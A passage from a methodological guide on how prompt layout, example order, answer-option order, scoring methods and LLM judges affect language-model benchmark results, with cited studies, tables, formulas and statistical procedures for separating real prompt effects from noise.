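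With four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0 to 85.9 percent on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The size of the gain depends somewhat on the content-free text. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5 percent without correction, 69.1 with "the" as the content-free text, 74.2 with "N/A" and 79.4 with "the man." Averaging over several such texts is a sensible precaution, and Zhao and colleagues used three.

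### When the correction is unavailable or harmful

The method needs the probability of each label. Many commercial models do not return these probabilities, and they mean little for a reasoning model. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token's probabilities.

The correction can also lower accuracy. In Zhao's experiments, the losses were small and mostly affected prompts that already worked well. With eight examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 95.6 to 95.3 percent. With one example, the 13B model's accuracy at finding departure dates in flight queries fell from 97.9 to 95.5 percent. Larger losses are possible in principle. If the model gives one label 0.98 and the other 0.02 when the input is "N/A", the division multiplies the second label's probability by 50, and a test item with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 switches to the second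 label. If one label really is rare, its low probability may have been justified, and the correction removes that useful bias.

"N/A" may not be neutral either, since it could easily appear where something is missing or has gone wrong. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a variant that uses random words from the task's texts instead. Another, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled test items.

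Sadrieh points out that the tester must re-estimate such corrections for each setting, and that the sensitivity returns without them. With retrieved examples, every test item has its own prompt and so needs its own "N/A" call, which doubles the number of calls. Some order effects remain even after correction. When Lu's team applied the correction to the 1.5B GPT-2 with two examples, accuracy rose considerably but still varied widely between prompts.

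### Recent models and retrieved examples

There is little evidence on example order in the newest models. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Reordering the examples changed the answer to at most 0.5 percent of problems on GSM8K, but it changed the outcome for 32 to 54 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that the order may influence which of a programming problem's many correct solutions the model writes, which would mean that a changed outcome is not necessarily an error.

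Testers who retrieve examples by similarity can arrange them from least to most similar, with the closest neighbour right before the test item. Recency bias is a reason to do this, because the example with the most influence is then also the most likely to have the right label. But a misleading neighbour does more harm in that position. In the earlier question about what John would find hardest to dust, GPT-3.5 copied the last example's answer.

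There is little direct evidence on how the order of retrieved examples affects output. In the KATE experiments with GPT-3, it had little or no effect. Lu and colleagues mention this result and report the opposite conclusion, but they used small random sets of examples, not retrieved ones. The two findings can both be true. With one fixed set, a bad order biases the model towards the same label on every test item. Retrieved sets differ from item to item, so the biases also differ and partly cancel out in the overall score.

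Ordering the examples from least to most similar is therefore a reasonable default, but no result here shows that it is the best order. The tester should at least use the same rule for all items and try the reverse order on held-out items. For a fixed set of examples, running several random orders and averaging the scores is better.

### Where to put the block of examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a whole block of five examples between four positions in the prompt: the start of the system message, the end of the system message, the start of the user message, and after the question. They tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks with 200 test items each. The table shows the ten models' average scores, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

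| Task and measure | Start of system message | End of system message | Start of user message | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| ARC (school science), accuracy | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| AG News, accuracy | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
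| XSum summaries, word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| GSM8K, word overlap (F1) | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |

Cobbina and Zhou recommend placing examples early. Their tables mainly support placing them anywhere before the question, since the three early positions gave nearly equal results on most tasks. On XSum and GSM8K, the start of the prompt was the worst of the three. The MNLI results are uninformative because the models were guessing among three labels.

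The paper puts the largest effect at 6, 20 or 50 points in different passages, but its tables contain a much larger one. Cohere's 8B model scored 93 percent on MMLU when the examples came at the start of the user message and 5 percent when they came after the question. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so losing the benefit of the examples can't explain the whole drop. When the examples come last, the prompt ends with a solved case instead of a question, and the model may have responded to that case or written something the scoring program could not read. Causal attention also prevents the model from using the examples when it encodes a question that comes before them.

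The largest models were mostly affected much less. Moving the examples from the start of the user message to after the question lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by 34 points at 3B, 1 point at 8B and 4 points at 70B. Qwen's score fell by 12 points at 1.5B and 28 at 7B, but rose by 1 at 72B.

No position for the examples was best for every model and task. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B scored 5.9 with the examples at the start of the system message and 41.9 with them after the question. These scores measure word overlap rather than accuracy, so the gap may come from how much of its working the model wrote out. Cobbina and Zhou also report the share of "improved" predictions, meaning wrong answers that became right. This share doesn't show the change in accuracy because it leaves out right answers that became wrong.

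The absolute scores also need caution. Zero-shot accuracy on MMLU averaged only 33.6 percent across models that include Qwen 72B, which suggests the program failed to read many of the zero-shot answers. The paper also lists a context window of 1,000 tokens, which is too short for five full news articles, so truncated prompts may have affected the summaries.

The early positions give such similar results that the choice between them can depend on cost. A fixed set of examples works well in the system message, where the provider can cache it. Retrieved examples should come after all the fixed text but before the question.

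### Reordering options and evidence in models from 2026

The order of answer options or pieces of evidence should not matter either. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on 18 models that accept text and images, six of them commercial. They ran each item in six orders and counted a flip if the answers were not all the same. They compared the content of the chosen options, since an option's letter changes with the order. The figures are the percentage of items with a flip.

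| What changes order | Mean of 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |

More capable models flipped less, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flipped least, averaged 13.4 percent. The last row is less certain because an LLM judge decided whether free-form answers agreed.

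Reordering the parts of a benchmark item changes the question if the item refers to their order. In one image collection, 52 of 70 items mentioned positions, as in "the second image", so Paruchuri and colleagues removed them. Anyone who shuffles a benchmark should check for such references.

Reordering can switch a model from one wrong answer to another, so not every changed answer is a new error. Across 26 combinations of Gemini model, task and type of reordering, mean accuracy was 62.9 percent with a single order. Always using the worst order would have lowered it by 4.9 percentage points, and always using the best would have raised it by 4.6.

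More reasoning helped on difficult questions. On a medical test, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking budget from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced flips from 41 to 28 percent. On the easier MMLU-Pro, the larger budget made almost no difference.

### Running the identical prompt again

Commercial models can give different answers to identical prompts. Small variations in how the provider's servers carry out the computation can change a token even when the temperature, which controls random sampling, is set to zero. Flip rates make this noise look larger because an item counts as flipped if just one of its six runs deviates. If each run had an independent 2 percent chance of departing from the usual answer, about 11 percent of items would show a flip (1 − 0.98⁶) even if the examples were never reordered.

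Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran one order six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate from the rate for six different orders:

excess due to order = flip rate across orders − flip rate for the identical prompt

Both terms must use the same number of runs, since extra runs can only increase the number of flips found. They did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero.

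| Test and model | Identical prompt | Different orders | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Medical images, Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Medical evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Medical evidence, Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

For Flash, most of the apparent order sensitivity on these two tests was noise. For the order of MMLU-Pro's answer options, 51 to 75 percent of the flip rate remained after subtracting noise. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, noise accounted for most of the flips.

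The flip rates for all 18 models still include this noise. The comparison between companies is especially uncertain because the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models did not accept a temperature setting, so they could not run at zero. In a separate check with three identical runs per prompt, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent answers in 28.7 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6.3 percent. But taking the majority answer of three runs for each order changed the six commercial models' flip rates by at most 4 points, which is some evidence that noise is not the main cause of the flips.

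### Decision models

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. These models do not write text, so random sampling of tokens plays no part in their answers. Other software uses the probabilities directly, for instance to route a customer's request.

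One study tested eight open models and two commercial ones on multiple-choice questions. Each question with K options was asked in K orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all K orders. On MMLU-Pro, it was 13.5 to 64.2 percent lower than average accuracy, in relative terms. Model size helped only a little, as a 27B model lost 3 points less than a 2.2B one.

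The loss grew with the number of options. On a test of recognising what a user wants, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8 percent of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2 percent with 151. Part of this growth comes from the measure, because a question with 151 options must be answered correctly in 151 orders instead of 4. If every order had an independent 99.5 percent chance of a correct answer, 98 percent of questions would be answered correctly in all 4 orders, but only 47 percent in all 151. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so this calculation doesn't fully explain the result, but it shows that worst-case figures for different numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

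Liu, Go and colleagues compared eight remedies on one small model. Correcting the output probabilities had little effect, even with a method similar to contextual calibration, and so did training on shuffled options. The most efficient remedy was tree attention, which lets each option's tokens attend to the question and to one another but not to the other options, so the order of the options can't affect the result. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points when they added tree attention to an already trained model, but didn't fall when they trained the model with it.

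A tester who can't change the model can rotate the options. With four options, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each option in each position once. The tester can then average the probabilities or take a majority vote. In the Gemini experiments by Paruchuri and colleagues, a majority vote over three orders raised mean accuracy by only 1.9 points, and a vote over six by 1.1. The main reason to rotate is therefore to make the score depend less on one arbitrary order.

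## Scoring the answers and measuring the spread across prompts

The way a tester marks answers can make a model seem more sensitive to the prompt than it is. If a scoring program recognises only certain phrasings, a template that leads the model to phrase its answers differently will score lower, even if the answers are just as good. The tester therefore needs a reliable way to mark answers before measuring how much the score varies between prompts.

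### Three ways to mark one answer

Suppose a question asks how long a character in a story was away. The reference answer is "50 years", and the model writes "Fifty years".

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of only the listed options and records the most probable one. Suppose the options are "20 years" and "50 years", and the second is correct. The model might give "Fifty years" a probability of 0.70, "20 years" 0.04 and "50 years" 0.03. Likelihood scoring would record "20 years", although the model would most likely have written the correct answer.

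Text matching compares the written answer with the reference. "Fifty years" fails an exact match and scores zero. A softer version, word-level F1, gives partial credit. Let P be the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One of the two words matches in each direction, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The wrong answer "Twenty years" would get the same score.

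An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and decides whether the answer matches the reference in meaning. It would very probably accept "Fifty years" and reject "Twenty years". However, it requires an extra model call for every answer and can make mistakes.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much conventional scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity. They used four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenbookQA (school science) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions). The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and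 SimpleQA (short factual questions).

Each benchmark had 12 templates. Those for the multiple-choice tests differed in wording, option labels and required answer format. Hua and colleagues first scored the answers conventionally, using likelihood for multiple choice, word-level F1 for NarrativeQA and, for MATH, a program that extracts and compares formulas. They then marked the written answers again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

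Under likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, mean accuracy was 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

To find out whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. For K models, with d the difference between a model's ranks under two templates,

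ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [K(K² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
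| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | none available | 0.81 |

The judge's figure for GPQA rises to 0.90 when all seven models are included. But a ranking becomes more stable when some models are much stronger than the rest, so comparing the same four models is fairer. The ranking of those four on GPQA still depended heavily on the template.

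Likelihood scoring may have done so badly because of the templates. One includes an instruction to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", but likelihood scoring compares the option labels at that position. All the labels are improbable there, so a slight preference unrelated to the question can decide the result.

On the multiple-choice tests, the experiment changed both how the models answered and how their answers were scored, by letting them write freely and having a judge read the results. The improvement may come mostly from the free writing. On MATH, where the models wrote freely under both scoring methods, a careful program produced rankings as stable as the judge's. A good program for extracting the chosen option might therefore work nearly as well as a judge on multiple-choice tests, but Hua and colleagues did not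 try one.

The improvement is not limited to newer models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018.

### Individual answers still change

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. This holds for many of their averages, but their human ratings show that individual answers still change. For these ratings, three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 produced the answers for the multiple-choice benchmarks, and GPT-4.1-mini produced the rest.

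| Benchmark | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Human readers judged the model right with some templates and wrong with others on 27 percent of the questions, and on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Random sampling can't explain these changes because the models always picked the likeliest token, although GPT-4.1-mini's answers may have varied slightly for technical reasons.

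Two templates would still agree on most questions. If each template had an independent 2.6 percent chance of changing a question's usual result, 73 percent of questions would have the same result under all 12 templates (0.974¹²). For GPQA, the corresponding chance of a changed result is 5.3 percent. Such changes can cancel out in the average, as in Sadrieh's experiments, so a benchmark score can stay steady while individual answers change.

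### The judge has a prompt too

Rewording an LLM judge's instruction can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes-or-no answer. To correct for random variation, as Paruchuri and colleagues did for order, they also gave each judge identical prompts twice. The effect of rewording is a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across wordings.

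| Judge's task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, repeated its verdict on a statement's truth 99.0 percent of the time with the same wording and 96.0 percent with a different one. For coherence, the figures were 91.6 and 73.6 percent. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the average drop in consistency from rewording shrank to 7.4 points.

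Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful. They also had no independent check that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some verdicts may have changed because the instructions differed in meaning.

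A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent for identical prompts and from 79.2 to 56.0 percent across wordings. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less reliable. For this reason, the averages in the table leave out any combination of judge and task with less than 90 percent agreement on identical prompts.

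In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of responses. Switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because the responses were deliberately close in quality and a majority of 20 votes on a near tie can change by chance. When the prompt was repeated unchanged at the default temperature, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figures were 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

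In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the instructions of seven judges. They added typing errors or line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms. They estimated the underlying quality of each text from all the ratings, then checked whether a given rating covered a similar range of quality under every version of the prompt. No judge met their standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of four criteria for summaries but not on coherence.

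More detailed instructions usually made the judges more consistent. Choi and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning helped further, but it did not help every judge. It made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria for dialogue.

These results don't overturn what Hua and colleagues found. Their judge compared each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than deciding unaided whether a statement is true. They also gave the judge the same instruction whichever template the tested model received. Rewording that instruction might shift all the scores, but it would not necessarily widen the gaps between templates.

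Their human ratings matched the judge's closely on most benchmarks. Agreement, measured on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 overall and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the people also agreed less with each other. A tester who uses a judge should give it the reference answer, ask only whether the two answers match, and keep its instruction fixed. Checking a sample of answers from each template by hand also helps, since the judge might handle some phrasings worse than others.

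### Average and maximum performance over paraphrases

With a sound scoring method, a tester can measure how scores vary across prompts. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) did this for paraphrased instructions on 39 tasks from three benchmarks, testing 16 open models and, on a smaller scale, four from OpenAI. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the paraphrases and people removed the faulty ones, leaving about 200 per task. People wrote 7 to 12 paraphrases for each of the other 14 tasks.

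The wording of the instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks. On 15 of them, at least one pair of paraphrases put more pairs of models in opposite order than in the same order. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. When the prompt asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-Large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

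Some of these figures are based on few items. The scores listed for the letter task are all multiples of 1/26, so it probably had one item for each letter of the alphabet. Even with so few items, a change of 46 points is too large to be chance, but a change of 10 could easily be. On the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues also required an exact match with the reference, so the criticism that Hua and colleagues make could also apply to their results.

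Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different purposes. If s₁ to sₙ are a model's scores with n paraphrases,

- MaxP = max sᵢ
- AvgP = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- CPS = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

MaxP, the maximum score across prompts, suits someone who is building a product and can choose one good prompt for it. AvgP, the average score, suits a developer who wants to describe a model that other people will prompt in their own ways. The combined performance score (CPS) is high when the maximum is high and the gap between the maximum and the average is small.

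On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest MaxP, 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's maximum and average differ by 0.57, so its CPS is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. Ranking by maximum score would put both models first, even though they failed with most wordings of the question. For most tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the three best by average or maximum.

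Removing faulty paraphrases by hand barely changed the rankings by any of the three measures, except on one task with a faulty scoring program. A tester can therefore let a language model write the paraphrases and then check only a few by hand.

### Estimating the whole distribution from a few runs

Running 100 templates on 1,000 items takes 100,000 model calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with PromptEval, which runs a small share of the template-item combinations and predicts the results of the rest. PromptEval estimates the distribution of scores across all the templates, whereas FormatSpread searches only for the best and worst layouts.

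The method uses item response theory, which test designers developed to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Here the template takes the place of the student. If θᵢ measures how well template i works and βⱼ how difficult item j is, the probability of a correct answer is

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A template with θ = 1.2 and an item with β = 0.2 give a probability of 0.73. With 100 templates, 1,000 items and a budget of 2,000 calls, the procedure is as follows:

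1. Pick one of the templates with the fewest runs so far. Pair it with one of the items that have the fewest runs, leaving out items it has already had. Repeat until the budget is gone. Each template then has 20 items, and each item has appeared with two templates.
2. Run these 2,000 prompts and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed results most probable. In the simple versions of the method this is a logistic regression, which a laptop can fit in seconds.
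4. Estimate each template's score by adding its correct answers to the predicted probabilities for the items it has not had, then dividing by the number of items. If a template got 15 of its 20 items right and the predictions for the other 980 add up to 686, its estimated score is 701 out of 1,000, or 70.1 percent.
5. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

The median score describes performance with a typical prompt. Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get. They report that they could accurately estimate these quantiles for 100 templates on MMLU with the compute needed for two ordinary evaluations.

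A single template's score on only twenty items would have a standard error of about 10 points. PromptEval can therefore calculate θ from a description of the template, such as its embedding, so that the estimate also draws on results from similar templates. The formula also assumes that a better template is better on every item. This does little harm if the tester wants only the distribution of average scores, but the formula cannot predict which items the model will get wrong with a particular template.

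### Larger collections and newer models

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied several features of a prompt together: 6 styles of option label, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, 13 phrasings, and either no examples or five. This makes 6,552 prompts per item. They ran five small open models on 100 items from each of 78 datasets and published the 250 million answers.

OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1 to 99 percent. This range is wider than a tester would normally see because some of the orders always put the correct option in the same position, such as first, so a model that prefers one position could be right almost always or almost never. Averaging over the other features is more useful, and it shows that the choice of phrasing changed the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 8 points.

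Adding five examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, but ranges above 20 points remained in the datasets that Habba and colleagues plot. They also found that, with limited runs, averaging the results for each phrasing, each separator and so on, then combining the values with the best averages, gives a better prompt than keeping the best one observed. Sclar and colleagues had found that improving a layout by one small change at a time worked no better than chance. The two results are compatible, because an average over many prompts depends much less on any one combination than a single comparison does.

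In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) include two stronger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: damaging words or spacing, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, adding text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing. In their checks, 99.8 percent of the changed prompts kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst version for each kind of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

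| Model | Damaged words or spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The drop of about 21 percent reported in the paper's abstract matches the effect of padding on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest result in the table. Damaged words lowered accuracy for every model, but a careful tester can avoid typing errors. The last column is closer to an ordinary choice between templates, and only GPT-5 lost more than a point there. That result may not hold for GPT-5 with more reasoning or for its successors. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average drop across three kinds of word damage shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

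A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. The 63 percent includes any change of order, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correctness into a part due to items and a part due to prompts. If a model answers an item correctly under a share q of the prompts, the variance within that item is q(1 − q). Suppose a model always gets one item right and gets a second right under half of the prompts. The average variance within items is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, and the variance between the two items' averages, 1 and 0.5, is 0.0625. The variance within items is the part due to prompts, so prompts account for two thirds of the total.

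In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the team ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from random variation.

On MMLU and GPQA, prompts accounted for more than half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models are now about equally competent on these tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. A model that cannot solve a question may guess differently whenever the prompt changes, which would also fit the finding that only 52 percent of GPQA questions were answered consistently right or consistently wrong across 12 templates.

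### How much spread chance alone produces

Templates that are equally good will still get different scores on a limited number of items. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70 percent accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If a tester ran ten equally good templates on ten separate samples of 1,000 items, the best and worst scores would differ by about 4.5 points on average. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the template matters.

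The expected spread grows with the number of templates, because each new template can raise the maximum or lower the minimum but can't bring the two closer together.

| Equally good templates | Expected spread on separate samples of 1,000 items |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 7.3 points |

Two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of templates and a similar number of items. The standard deviation of the scores is easier to compare because it doesn't systematically grow as the tester adds templates. With 100 items per template, as in much of Mizrahi's and Habba's work, the standard error of a template's score is 4.6 points at 70 percent accuracy.

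Running every template on the same items reduces this noise considerably. If a sample happens to contain many hard items, it lowers all the scores together and leaves the differences between them mostly unchanged. Only items that one template gets right and another gets wrong affect the difference. If two equally good templates disagree in this way on a share d of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

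√(d / n)

If two templates are scored on the same 1,000 items and disagree on 10 percent of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 points for separate samples. If every pair among ten equally good templates disagrees that often, using the same items reduces the expected spread from 4.5 to about 2.2 points. The remaining noise is uncertainty about how the templates would compare on new items, since the difference between two deterministic runs on the 1,000 tested items is exact.

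A tester can estimate how much spread to expect by chance directly from the results:

1. Run every template on the same items and make a table with one row per item, one column per template, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong.
2. Shuffle the entries within each row at random. This keeps the difficulty of each item but removes any consistent advantage of one template over another.
3. Calculate each column's average and the spread between the highest and lowest.
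4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, and compare the real spread with the shuffled ones.

If the real spread is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, at least some of the templates probably differ in average accuracy on items of this kind. Otherwise, the test has not shown such a difference, but the templates may still lead to different answers on many individual items.

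## Testing opinions, values and awareness of being tested

Layout effects are harder to detect in opinion surveys than in mathematics tests, because opinion questions have no correct answers to check against. A layout that favours the answer "Very important" to "How important is religion in your life?" can make a model look religious. Format effects can also distort research on whether models recognise that they are being tested.

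### Reversing the answer scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model expresses the same cultural values when a survey's layout changes. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four ordered options, numbered 1 to 4 from top to bottom. In one version of a question about religion, option 1 was "Very important" and option 4 was "Not at all important". The other version reversed the order of the answers, so "Very important" became option 4.

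They also varied whether the model had to reply with only the number or with the option's full text. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114. Changes in layout often had a larger effect than that. A tester who used only one layout could therefore match a model to a culture that it would no longer resemble if the scale were reversed.

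The real shifts may be even larger than the reported ones. Khan and colleagues define the effect of a change between two layouts as

|w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

where μ is the mean answer with each layout and w is that layout's share of the answers. With equal shares, this comes to half the difference between the two means. The experiment also leaves the cause open, because reversing the scale changes both the position and the number of each option. A model could favour the first line, or it could favour the number 1.

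In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a large order effect in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They told it to answer questions from the World Values Survey as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. Reversing the response options moved the mean answer by 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the group. The groups barely differed from each other, and with the options reversed, all ten means were between 0.25 and 0.27. Averaging over all the questions could hide opposite differences on individual ones, but a tester who compared only the means would mostly be measuring the order of the options.

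Williams and colleagues corrected for this by flipping the scale in half of the 500 samples they drew for each question. This balances the mean but can distort the spread of opinion. A model that always chose the last option would give one extreme answer in half the samples and the opposite extreme in the other half, which would look like a deeply divided population with a moderate average. The tester should compare the two orders before combining them.

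### Training that teaches option numbers

In Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the order of the options determined which group a model appeared to agree with. The study trained base models on answers to American opinion surveys and varied the share that matched one group's majority view, for instance that of Democrats rather than Republicans. The agreement score is

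n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer to 70 questions and the Republican answer to 30 scores 0.70. With the template used in training, the models exaggerated any imbalance in their training data. Liu and colleagues then tested the same models with four other templates.

| Change to the template | Effect on the agreement scores |
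|---|---|
| Ask for the model's "own view", or add that there is no right answer | The range of scores across training mixtures changed by at most 0.15 |
| Label the options with letters instead of numbers | The range shrank by up to 0.60 |
| Reverse the order of the options | The trend usually reversed |

When the answer options were listed in reverse order, training on more Democratic answers usually made a model look more Republican. The models had probably learned which number to give. The training data always listed a question's options in the same order, so learning the number worked as well as learning the opinion. This habit also affected an unrelated common-sense test with options 1 and 2. Depending on their opinion training, models chose "1" on 13 to 95 percent of the questions, although it was correct on 51 percent.

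Liu and colleagues conclude that the exaggeration is robust to the choice of template. The first row of the table supports this conclusion, but it is hard to call an opinion a value if it reverses with the order of the options. Three instruction-tuned models without such opinion training were also sensitive to order. On about half of the questions, they chose differently with reversed options than with the other templates.

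### Neutral options, scales and roles

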